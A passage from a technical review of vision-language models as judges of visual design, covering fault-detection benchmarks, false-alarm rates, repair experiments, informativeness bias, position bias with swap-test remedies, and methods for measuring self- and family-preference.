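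The yes-or-no results may be less impressive than they look. In one of An and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on flawed designs got 20.7% of the yes-or-no questions right. The obvious explanation is that it learned to answer "flawed" every time. If so, about a fifth of the labels are "flawed", and a model that never reported a flaw would score about 79%, more than GPT-5. This explanation is uncertain, because the same training gave 53% on choosing the region, where a model that always marked a flaw could have scored at most about 21%. But the possibility is a good reason to report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately, as AUV-BENCH does for naming the area.

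An and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have no clear advantage, and the results for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro support this. Prompts that asked for step-by-step analysis did not help either. However, the comparison does not fully separate reasoning from non-reasoning models, because An and colleagues count GPT-5, the best model, as non-reasoning, although OpenAI's GPT-5 models can reason before they answer. The safer conclusion is that general reasoning did not make up for weak perception in models of that generation.

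Explanations tied to specific regions helped more. To build AesEval-Train, a training set of 30,000 questions, An and colleagues had strong VLMs label altered designs, with a few human answers as examples and the position of the altered element as a hint. GPT models then wrote explanations that gave the coordinates of each element they mentioned. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on this set raised its average IoU from 0.051 to 0.223, slightly above GPT-5's. Training on the same questions and answers without the explanations raised it to only 0.078, so most of the gain in locating faults came from the explanations.

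The gain on the yes-or-no question, from 63.9% to 69.9%, is harder to interpret. Accuracy fell on seven of the twelve indicators in An and colleagues' results, although they describe the improvements as consistent across all indicators. It fell from 94% to 74% on legibility and from 91% to 67% on contrast, but rose from 14% to 66% on colour psychology. Such extreme starting values suggest that the untrained model gave nearly the same answer for every design on some indicators, and training may mainly have stopped it from doing so. The test designs also come from the same alteration program as the training set, so the trained model probably scores higher on them than it would on a designer's real drafts.

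### Single screens and false alarms

*ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, November 2026) gives the newest models a similar test. The model gets one phone screenshot, with no clean copy to compare it with, and has to draw a box around every fault or report that there are none. Some faults would be wrong in any design, such as text that runs off the screen or a button too small to tap. Others only break the page's own style, such as a button with sharp corners among round ones. Of the 2,765 screenshots in the main test, 607 have no faults.

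| Judge | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated pages flagged | General faults found | Style faults found | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% | 0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 66% | 40% | 26% | 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 45% | 31% | 17% | 0.22 |
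| ProofJudge | 2% | 9% | 59% | 25% | 0.48 |

Claude Opus 5.5 found the most faults of the five general models, but it also flagged most of the clean pages. Gemini 4 Argon flagged the fewest clean pages, but most of its flags would still be false alarms where faults are uncommon. If 10 pages in 100 had one fault each, at these rates it would correctly box about 4 of the 10 faults and flag about 16 of the 90 clean pages.

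Some of the false alarms may be justified. One of the researchers checked 481 test items by hand and found 85 mislabelled, including "clean" pages that had a fault. Excluding all 85 changed no model's F1 by more than 0.01, so the wrong labels do not explain the poor scores.

The models are much better at answering questions about design principles than at applying them. When Sun and colleagues asked about the principles in words, the frontier models got at least 28 of 31 questions right. When a red box marked the fault, they named it correctly in 41 to 59 of 70 cases. They had more trouble finding the fault on an unmarked page without also flagging parts that were fine.

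A separate test of text layout suggests why. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol found 86% and 100% of the words broken in the middle, but only 17% and 27% of the labels whose letters touched. They also flagged more than half of the pages on which every comparable label had the same wide spacing. A label with wide spacing is inconsistent only if its neighbours have normal spacing, so the models seem to react to an unusual value without comparing it with the rest of the page. (Claude Opus 5.5 found 73% of the touching letters, but it flagged 80% of the clean pages in this test.)

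ProofJudge is a nine-billion-parameter model that Sun and colleagues trained on pages with faults made by the same program. It reports a fault only when its confidence is high, and this rule accounts for most of its low rate of false alarms. Without the rule, it flagged 25% of clean real screens and 58% of clean generated pages, though its F1 was still 0.46. On 600 real Android screenshots from an older collection, it correctly judged whether a screen had a display problem 73% of the time, compared with 84% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its lead therefore depends partly on how closely its training pages resemble the test.

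Models also do poorly on display faults that were not made by a program. On *UI-Lens*, a 2026 benchmark of 4,759 Chinese-language interface pages annotated by design experts, ten models averaged F1 scores of 20% for overflowing text, 31% for overlapping containers, and 11% for text that is inconsistent from one screen to the next.

A fluent critique can hide such misses. In the example photo critiques in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), small models praised accidental blur as selective focus that creates depth, while frontier models such as GPT-5.5 identified the defect and suggested the same remedies as people did. Both kinds of model wrote longer critiques than the human ones shown beside them and covered most aspects of the picture whatever the question was, so a reader who judged by thoroughness alone could easily trust a critique that had missed the defect.

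### From diagnosis to repair

A design critique is mainly useful for fixing the design. In AUV-BENCH's repair task, each model gets a damaged page's code and screenshot, along with its own diagnosis, and edits the code. A repair passes if it removes all the faults, keeps the content and leaves the rest of the page largely alone. Claude Opus 5 passed on 75.6% of pages and Grok 4.6 on 70.0%, although Grok had completed the whole diagnosis on only 2.9%.

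A correct diagnosis still helps a model repair a page. Deng and colleagues compared repairs of the same pages with and without the model's own diagnosis. They counted a diagnosis as correct if the model picked the damaged page and named the right areas. Correct diagnoses raised the pass rate by 8.7 points for Qwen3.7-Plus, 17.2 for Kimi-K3 and 24.2 for Qwen3.8-Max. Wrong diagnoses lowered Kimi-K3's pass rate by 17.5 points, and the other two models gained much less from them than from correct ones.

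Sun and colleagues found the same harm with a stronger model making the repairs. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol the code and screenshots of 85 pages with one style fault each and 40 clean pages:

| Hint given to GPT-6.1 Sol | Faults fixed | Clean pages altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 12% |
| The true fault | 95% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon's findings | 55% | 15% |
| ProofJudge's findings | 25% | 0% |

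When GPT-6.1 Sol received a judge's findings, its instructions were to fix only the reported problems that were real. A missed or misplaced fault therefore prevented a repair that the model could usually make without the findings. These faults were easy for a model with the code because the right value for a corner or colour appeared elsewhere on the page. A judge's findings may be more useful when only a screenshot is available, but Sun and colleagues did not test that.

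### Judging from something other than the picture

Because repair from code is easy, the models may not rely much on seeing the page. When Deng and colleagues removed only the screenshot from the repair task, Qwen3.7-Plus's pass rate barely changed, from 34.2% to 33.2%, and Kimi-K3's fell from 57.3% to 53.8%. Qwen3.8-Max depended on the screenshot much more, and its pass rate fell from 54.7% to 25.3%.

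Deng and colleagues call this an HTML-based shortcut. A square corner among round ones appears in the code as one value that differs from the others, so a model can correct it without seeing the page. But the experiment does not remove all visual information, because each model still had the diagnosis it had made from the screenshots. Kimi-K3's diagnoses were often useful, and they may have carried some visual information into its repairs. Still, a successful repair is poor evidence that a model can see the fault.

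An and colleagues ran a similar test on judging itself. They gave GPT-4o the AesEval-Bench questions but left out either the image, the explanation of the indicator, or the file of positions, fonts and colours. Removing the image lowered performance the most on all three tasks. This is direct evidence that at least one judge used the image when assessing graphic designs, even when it also had a detailed description.

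The picture mattered much less when VLMs judged written answers to questions about images. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could choose which of two answers people preferred, with and without the image. On one set of questions, GPT-4o chose the preferred answer 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. The largest drop for any model across two sets of questions was about four percentage points.

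Zou and colleagues attribute this to informativeness bias, a preference for the answer with more detail even when the image contradicts it. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park, but the name isn't visible in the picture. One answer says so correctly, while the other invents a name and claims that it is written on a bench. The judge picks the invented name, although the same model answers that the name can't be determined when it is asked directly.

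The bias is a judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer minus its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the less informative one. GPT-4o labeled which answer was more informative in a separate call without the image. As a judge, GPT-4o scored 85.3% when people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one, so its bias was 59.0 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 40.6 points. GPT-4o's overall accuracy looks respectable only because people preferred the less informative answer in 32% of pairs.

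Length explains only part of the effect, since GPT-4o's bias was still 44.6 points among answers of nearly equal length. A difference in taste may explain another part. Zou and colleagues assume that people who chose the less informative answer did so because it was more accurate, but some may have preferred a plainer reply.

The proposed remedy, BIRCH, has the judge correct both answers against the image, merge the corrected versions into one reference, and compare the original answers with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.8%. But when people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o still agreed with them only 45.3% of the time, which is below chance.

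Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested 26 more recent and older models with a different method. A judge scores an answer to a question about an image from 1 to 10, then scores the same answer again after a change to what it sees. Five kinds of change should lower the score, such as a black image in place of the real one, an unrelated image, or an unrelated question. Four others should leave it alone, such as a harmless visual change or a redundant caption. For the first group, the measure is the share of the possible drop that occurs,

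$$\frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1},$$

where $y$ is the original score and $\hat{y}$ the new one. A score that falls from 9 to 1 gives 1, and one that falls from 9 to 8 gives 0.125.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | No question and black image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (with reasoning) | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (with reasoning) | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
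| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

At GPT-5.1's average rate, an answer that scored 9 with the real image would still score about 7.5 with a black one. Nearly every judge noticed an unrelated question (0.98 on average), so they checked the answer against the text much more reliably than against the picture. Model age does not explain the differences, since Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 all date from late 2025. Reasoning usually helped here, and it raised Claude Opus 4.5's average over all nine tests from 0.82 to 0.86.

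Overall results changed little when Lee and colleagues let three of the judges refuse to give a score, which is arguably the right response to a black image. Telling a judge to inspect the question, image and answer in turn helped somewhat more, raising Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.66 to 0.73 and GPT-5 mini from 0.61 to 0.65.

Neither informativeness bias nor these failures has been shown in judgments of design quality. Lee and colleagues' 1,804 samples include 89 with screenshots of websites or apps, but the judge scores an answer about the screen rather than the screen itself. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) is a little closer to judging design because it covers generated images as well as written answers. It also reports that judges miss some inserted errors.

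The risk is probably greatest when a design judge has a lot of text to read. For example, the judge in Chowdhury and colleagues' study assessed written recommendations for improving websites. A detailed but mistaken recommendation could score well for the same reason as the invented park name. A judge that compares two posters has no written answers to choose between, but it may still rely on the brief or the page's code. A team can check for this by replacing the design with a blank image and seeing whether the score drops sharply.

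## Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose a design because of its place in the prompt. When a judge compares two posters, their order alone can change the verdict. A poor poster can win because it came first, even when the judge sounds decisive.

### Bias, chance and ties

Verdicts also change by chance. To separate chance from position bias, researchers compare how often verdicts reverse when the pictures are swapped with how often they reverse when the question is repeated in the same order. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) did this with pairs of edited photographs. Repeating the question reversed 1.0% to 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge, while swapping the pictures reversed up to 60.9%. The 60.9% came from Qwen3.5-Plus, which reversed 10.5% of its verdicts when the question was repeated, so chance explains little of its instability.

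A judge can give consistent verdicts across repeated runs and still be badly biased by the order of the options. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, repeated runs of Gemini 3 Pro with the options in the same order agreed on 83% to 87% of comparisons. But human-made edits won 55.6% of comparisons with AI-made edits when the human-made edit came first, and 20.2% when it came second.

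If two designs are equally good, a judge that answers "equal" in both orders is right. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), a study of text judges, calls this stable abstention and counts it separately from an "equal" in only one order. A judge that must name a winner can't abstain, so it may pick the first image whenever two designs are close. A forced-choice test will then count legitimate ties as position bias.

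Even a judge with no position bias will sometimes choose the same position after the order is swapped. If it guesses at random each time, it will do so on half of all pairs. A failure rate well above 50% therefore requires position bias, while much of a lower rate may come from guessing.

### The swap test

Zhu and colleagues measured position bias on TASTE with a rule from MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark for chatbots. They always took the model's most probable answer, which removes most of the chance variation. The test has four steps:

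1. Show the judge designs A and B, in that order, and record its choice.
2. Show the same pair with B first.
3. If both answers name the same design, the verdict is order-consistent. It earns 1 point if it matches the designer majority and 0 if it does not.
4. If the answers name different designs, count the pair as a tie worth half a point.

Let $b$ be the share of order-dependent verdicts and $c$ the accuracy on the remaining pairs. The overall accuracy is then

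$$A = 0.5\,b + (1-b)\,c.$$

An order-dependent verdict also averages half a point without any correction, because it is right in one order and wrong in the other. $A$ is therefore the judge's average accuracy over the two orders, and a single call in a random order would have the same expected accuracy. The second call is useful because it shows which verdicts depend on position.

For Qwen3-VL-4B, $b$ was 0.775 and $A$ was 0.530. The order-dependent pairs contribute 0.5 × 0.775 = 0.3875, which leaves 0.1425 for the other 22.5% of pairs, so

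$$c = \frac{0.530 - 0.3875}{0.225} \approx 0.63.$$

Zhu and colleagues report 0.630. The formula also fits four of the other five models:

| Model | Order-dependent verdicts ($b$) | Reported accuracy on the rest ($c$) | $A$ from the formula | Reported $A$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.439 | 0.546 | 0.526 | 0.528 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.463 | 0.567 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.551 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.525 |
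| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.679 | 0.613 | 0.536 | 0.539 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.775 | 0.630 | 0.529 | 0.530 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 0.868 | 0.656 | 0.521 | 0.509 |

Kimi-VL's figures are inconsistent. An overall accuracy of 0.509 implies a $c$ of about 0.57, not the published 0.656. Averaging criterion by criterion gives about 0.54, which does not match either. One of the published numbers is probably wrong, or the calculation includes a step that the paper leaves out.

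The rates are very high. Kimi-VL gave order-dependent verdicts on about 87% of pairs, as would a judge that ignored both images and chose the first one 93% of the time. Rates also varied by criterion. Qwen3-VL-4B's rate was 0.900 for colour harmony but 0.529 for overall preference in the craft panel. Qwen3-VL-32B's highest rates were for colour accuracy (0.658) and spatial accuracy (0.652), both of which concern fidelity to the brief. This contradicts Zhu and colleagues' claim that the more abstract craft criteria consistently produced the most position bias in every model.

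### Why less bias did not bring more accuracy

Within the Qwen family, the order-dependent share fell from 0.775 to 0.679 to 0.463 as the models grew, but overall accuracy stayed between 0.530 and 0.539. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which the more biased models rely on position more often but perceive the designs better when they do commit, so the two effects cancel. They support this with a rank correlation of 0.94 between $b$ and $c$ across the six models.

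That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula can be rearranged as

$$c - 0.5 = \frac{A - 0.5}{1 - b},$$

so if $A$ is about the same for every model, $c$ has to rise with $b$. At an accuracy of 0.53, a model with a $b$ of 0.44 must have a $c$ of about 0.55, and a model with a $b$ of 0.775 must have a $c$ of about 0.63. The correlation also depends on Kimi-VL's doubtful figure. With 0.57 in place of 0.656 it drops to about 0.77, which could easily be chance with six models.

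A simpler explanation is that a biased judge is consistent only on easy pairs. For example, two equally able judges might compare 100 pairs of designs. On 20 pairs they can see a difference and are right 65% of the time. On the other 80 they have only faint impressions, which are right half the time. One judge favours the first image strongly enough to override these faint impressions, so it is consistent only on the 20 easier pairs. The other has no such bias and is consistent on all 100. Both score 13 + 40 = 53. But despite their equal ability, $c$ is 65% for the biased judge and 53% for the unbiased one.

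The Qwen results look similar. The largest model gave consistent verdicts on 31% more of the pairs than the smallest. If it did as well as the smallest model on the pairs the smallest judged consistently, it was right on only about 52% of the additional pairs. The largest model had much less position bias than the smallest but was not much better at telling the designs apart.

A single judge also chose better when the order of the images did not change its choice. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) had a Qwen model choose among several images for each of 300 prompts. Its gain over random choice was 0.047 on all prompts and 0.123 on the 46% where it chose the same image in every order. Better perception cannot explain the difference, because the same model made all the choices.

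However, the pairs that are easy for the models may not be the ones that people find easy. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a test on pairs of web pages, order-dependent verdicts were no more common on pairs that experts had called ties than on other pairs. A direct check on TASTE would be to compare all six models on the pairs that every one of them judged consistently.

### Leading models on posters

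Lai and colleagues measured the effect on 1,740 pairs of generated posters, keeping only pairs on which at least three of four professional annotators agreed. They ran every pair with the better poster first and again with it second. Posters in the Basic set varied widely in quality, and those in the Advanced set were closer together. The table gives accuracy in each position:

| Judge | Basic, better poster first | Basic, better poster second | Advanced, better poster first | Advanced, better poster second |
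| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 89.9% | 39.2% | 98.7% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.7% | 33.3% | 95.2% | 28.8% |
| GPT-5 | 90.4% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 83.1% | 81.8% | 68.6% |
| UnifiedReward-think | 75.1% | 61.5% | 52.6% | 48.5% |
| PosterReward-Pairwise | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 83.6% |

Most of the general models favoured the first poster, though Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned towards the second on the Basic set. The gap between the two positions is the minimum share of verdicts that depended on order, so Qwen3-VL-Plus must have changed its choice on at least 84.5% of the Advanced pairs. GPT-5 had a much smaller gap of 10 to 14 points, and its average accuracy was 85.4% on Basic and 82.9% on Advanced.

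The wording of the question could explain part of this. Lai and colleagues asked "Is Image 1 better than Image 2?", so a model that tends to answer "yes" would also appear to favour the first image. Asking whether Image 2 is better in half of the comparisons would separate a tendency to say "yes" from a preference for the first image. Labels such as A and B could also influence the choice, but they are not the whole cause. *When the Judge Acts* replaced the letters with meaningless codes, and the Qwen model still chose the first image in 51.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected if its choices were spread evenly across positions.

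### Newer models and web pages

Some newer models are much more consistent, but not all are. On 616 pairs of edited photographs, Huang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same verdict after the order was swapped on 90% of pairs, GPT-5.5 on 85%, Kimi K2.5 on 80%, GPT-4o on 69% and Qwen3.5-Plus on 35%. The models could declare a tie, and a tie in both orders counted as the same verdict. The exact rates may not carry over to designs.

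A judge that passes a swap test can still be influenced by other irrelevant factors. When Huang and colleagues added a false note that 90% of human evaluators preferred one of the images, all five judges chose that image more often.

Verdicts depended less on presentation order in Li and colleagues' study of web pages than in TASTE. Claude 4 Sonnet gave the same verdict in both orders on 89.6% of pairs, DeepSeek-V3 on 84.1% and GPT-4.1 on 83.3%. GPT-4.1 chose whichever page came second on 15.8% of pairs and whichever came first on only 0.9%, while DeepSeek-V3, which read only the code, leaned towards the first. Claude's inconsistent verdicts were split almost evenly between the first page (5.7% of pairs) and the second (4.7%), which looks more like uncertainty on close pairs than a bias towards either position.

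Ordinary accuracy figures would not have revealed this position bias. Swapping the pages changed GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts by only 0.3 points, because the better page was in each position about equally often and the errors cancelled out.

Even a stronger model can have difficulty judging interfaces. In Bougie and colleagues' A/B tests, GPT-5's average accuracy was 61.9%, but it chose correctly in both orders for only 31.1% of pairs. If it always named a winner, its verdict changed with the order for twice the difference, or 61.6% of pairs. Two versions of one page in an A/B test may differ less than two pages by different models, which would give position more influence on the verdict.

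### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to shuffle the order of the designs, which takes no extra computation. This stops position from favouring one generator over many comparisons, but any single verdict may still depend on which design came first. Telling the judge to ignore the order is also easy but seems to do little. When Li and colleagues included such an instruction in their prompt for scoring pages on a scale, consistency was between 83.5% and 87.9%. With a shorter prompt without it, consistency was between 83.3% and 89.6%.

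Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many calls and identifies the unreliable verdicts, but doesn't replace them with better ones. This leaves Qwen3-VL-4B without a usable verdict on more than three quarters of the pairs in TASTE.

The model's probabilities can help recover some of those pairs. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) add up a design's log-odds over both orders. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing that design to the probability of choosing the other. Suppose the judge slightly prefers A, with log-odds of 0.4, but being first adds 1.0. With A first, the log-odds for A are 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and the judge picks A. With B first, they are 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, and it picks B. The swap test would record a tie, but the sum is 0.8, so A wins. The method needs access to the probabilities, and the position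 effect cancels only if it is equally strong in both orders.

Researchers can also estimate a judge's position effect from a sample and subtract it. *DIAL* (2026) does this for text judges and reports that the effect differs between judges in size and direction, so each judge needs its own correction.

Costs rise quickly as the number of designs grows. Chang and colleagues compared several methods of choosing an image, all with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. The last column of the table shows how much higher humans rated the image each method chose than a random one, as a share of the gain from always choosing the highest-rated image.

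| Method | Calls for eight images | Choices changed by reordering | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images in one prompt | 1 | 62.5% | 27.6% |
| All images, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Each image scored alone | 8 | 0% | 31.0% |
| Each pair in one order | 28 | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Each pair in both orders, counting votes | 56 | 15.6% | 35.1% |
| Each pair in both orders, adding log-odds | 56 | 0% | 38.0% |

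The last method, Swap-Pair, also discards any image that a rival clearly dominates, so the log-odds may not explain all of its lead. Even so, it recovered well under half of the possible gain. Removing the order effect does not make up for a judge's poor ability to assess visual quality. The ratings also came from a general image benchmark, not from designers.

Even after averaging over several orders, the other images in the prompt can change the judge's choice. Chang and colleagues added a fourth image to sets of three, always one that the judge itself ranked below the top two. They compared adding each of fifty different images with adding each of fifty near-identical copies of one image. The share of sets in which the winner depended on the added image was 22 to 31 percentage points higher with the different images. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the difference was 22.4 points with a single order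 and 24.7 after averaging. Showing only two images at a time nearly eliminated this difference.

Training on balanced data shifts the work of reducing position bias to before the judge is used. Lai and colleagues randomly swapped the better and worse posters when they trained PosterReward-Pairwise, and its accuracy in the two positions differed by no more than two points. Similar accuracy does not prove that individual verdicts are stable, however. The model was wrong on about 16% of Advanced pairs in each order, so swapping the posters could have changed its verdict on anywhere from almost none of the pairs to about 32%. *VisionQ* (2026) tested a trained judge more directly by moving the candidate images along by one position. The judge chose the same image after the move on 58% of questions, up from 37% before training, so position still affected many of its answers.

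Scoring each design alone requires one call per design and eliminates the order, but also the direct comparison. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 agreed with experts on 70.3% of web page pairs when it compared them and on 60.9% when it scored each page separately. Separate scores can also be noisy. When Huang and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to rate the same edited photographs again, its ratings changed by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points out of 10 on average, although it was the steadiest of their five judges when the order of a pair changed.

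## Self-preference and family preference

Swapping the order of two designs reveals whether order affects the judgement, but a judge can also favour a design because of the model that made it. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own output. Family preference is the tendency to overrate the output of related models, such as those from the same company or built on the same base model.

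Self-preference and family preference are hard to measure, since a judge may rank its own work first simply because it is the best. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with written answers. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. Three other models, whose combined verdict served as the reference, chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had if anything underrated its own answers, even though it rated them higher than Llama did.

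### What counts as a judge's own work

When a VLM writes the code for a web page, the page is its own output, although the judge often sees only a screenshot. A poster usually comes from a separate image generator, so GPT-5 judging a picture from GPT-Image is at most a case of family preference. Companies publish little about how much the two models share. A few models can both generate and judge images. *SRUM* (2025), for example, has such models score their own images and then trains them on those scores.

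Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, explain self-preference in text by familiarity. A model tends to write wording it considers probable, and judges tend to overrate probable wording, so a judge should rate its own sentences especially highly. This explanation applies poorly to screenshots, which contain little of the model's wording. Self-preference in design would more likely come from a learned preference for certain layouts, or from flaws the model fails to notice. A model that overlooks two overlapping labels when it codes a page may also overlook them when it judges the page.

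### Comparing every judge with every generator

Koyama and colleagues' method, Philautia-Eval (April 2026), uses the same models as generators and judges:

1. Each model writes a caption for every image.
2. Each model scores all the captions. The average scores form a table with one row per generator and one column per judge.
3. Each column is standardised: subtract the judge's mean and divide by its standard deviation. This removes differences in strictness and in the range of scores.
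4. Each row is standardised in the same way, which removes differences in quality between generators, as far as the judges agree on them.

The diagonal then shows how each judge's opinion of its own work compares with the other judges' opinions. In this invented example with three models, each cell shows the raw score, the value after step 3 and the value after step 4:

| Generator | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
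| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 → 1.22 → **0.71** | 60 → 0 → −1.41 | 80 → 1.22 → 0.71 |
| B | 80 → 0 → 0 | 70 → 1.22 → **1.22** | 60 → −1.22 → −1.22 |
| C | 70 → −1.22 → −0.71 | 50 → −1.22 → −0.71 | 70 → 0 → **1.41** |

Judge A's scores have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 8.16, so its score of 90 becomes (90 − 80)/8.16 = 1.22. The first row then has a mean of 0.816 and a standard deviation of 0.577, which gives (1.225 − 0.816)/0.577 = 0.71. Model A has the lowest value on the diagonal, even though it gives itself the highest score in the table, because judge C also ranks it first. Model C has the highest value because it ranks itself second while the other two judges rank it last.

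Koyama and colleagues applied the method to 12 VLMs, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each model captioned 4,500 photographs and scored all 54,000 captions twice, with and without human-written reference captions, which produced about 1.29 million scores. Every diagonal value was positive in both settings. If each value were equally likely to be positive or negative, all 12 would be positive by chance about once in 4,096 tries.

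With reference captions, the lowest values were 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.55 for GPT-4o, and the highest were 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. The highest possible value with 12 judges is about 3.32, so most of the disagreement about InternVL's captions came from InternVL itself. But the method does not show how large that disagreement was in points. If two of three judges gave a generator a standardised score of 0.50 and the third gave it 0.51, step 4 would still turn the 0.51 into 1.41.

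Some related models also favoured one another. Four of the VLMs are built on Qwen language models, and 9 of the 12 scores they gave each other were positive. That was the second-highest count among the 495 possible groups of four, possibly tied with others. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models, one of which reuses parts of its training data. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other despite coming from different companies, so company names are only a rough guide to which models share preferences.

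All of these results concern captions, not designs. A model may also favor its own caption because it misreads the picture in the same way when writing the caption and when judging it. This may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to a caption it had written, which described some pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not there. Most other judges scored that caption below their own averages.

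### A taste that models share

Step 4 also removes any preference that all the judges share. If every model overrated GPT-4o's captions by the same amount, Philautia-Eval would not detect it. Detecting a shared preference requires human-made work, human judges, or both.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of trials, while people chose them 36% of the time.

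To see whether models also favoured their own text, Żatuchin compared the average of the table's diagonal with the average of the other cells. The difference is the own-model premium. In the three-by-three example above, it is 76.7 − 66.7 = 10 points. In the real data, models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the premium was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

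The test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 5 points, so a large average premium is unlikely in these data, but the test could easily miss one of 2 points. If one judge favours itself and another does the opposite, the two effects can also cancel out in the average. The models all date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

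This result does not contradict Philautia-Eval, which shows the direction of a preference better than its size. The tasks also differ, since both product descriptions were based on the same facts and a judge therefore had less opportunity to repeat its own mistake. Żatuchin makes a similar point about another experiment, in which models chose between retrieved and generated passages. The own-model premium there was 14.8 points, but a model's own passage also tended to agree with the model's prior beliefs.

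Other studies of text have found family preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) did not let any judge score its own output. According to Żatuchin's summary, the study found that judges from four open-weight families raised the scores of related models by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

### Estimates based on human scores

If people have scored the same outputs, a regression can estimate the size of each judge's bias. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, model a judge's score as

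$$\tilde S = \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own output}] + \lambda\,[\text{same family}] + \text{error},$$

where $S$ is the average human score, $\delta_j$ is the judge's leniency and $\beta_j$ is how closely its scores follow the human ones. (The full version also has terms for the quality being scored.) The brackets equal 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is the self-preference and $\lambda$ the family preference. With $\beta_j = 0.8$, $\gamma_j = 0.25$ and no leniency, a judge would give 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to an unrelated model's answer if people had scored both at 0.5.

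The data covered 5,364 written answers from nine models, each scored by three trained raters. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude models also favoured answers from other models in their families. Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. The biases were small, but so were the differences between good models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-preference, on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1.0.

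The regression treats any quality that the human scores miss as bias, so a judge whose answers are better than the three noisy raters recognised will appear to favour itself. The raters' average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28. TASTE's designers agreed even less, at about 0.15, so this would be a serious problem for a study of design, which would need many ratings per item.

Chen and colleagues used a simpler measure, the difference between a judge's win rate for its own answers and the reference win rate. For Qwen2.5 models judged against Llama-3.1-70B, this difference fell from 41.7 points for the smallest model to 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. They conclude that larger models have less self-preference, but the smallest model may just have been unable to judge. If its reference win rate were 8%, picking winners at random would raise its win rate to about 50%, a difference of 42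 points without any favouritism.

| Method | Reference for quality | What it can detect | What it can miss or confuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philautia-Eval | Average of all the judges | Which judges favour which generators | The size of the bias, and any taste that all judges share |
| Żatuchin's reanalysis | Average effect of each writer and each judge | A shared taste, and an average own-model premium above about 3 points | Smaller premiums, and opposite biases that cancel |
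| Regression | Human scores | The size of each judge's self-preference and family preference | Real quality that the human scores miss |
| Chen and colleagues' measure | Verdicts of three other models | A judge's excess win rate for its own work | Random guessing by a weak judge |

### Tests on generated images

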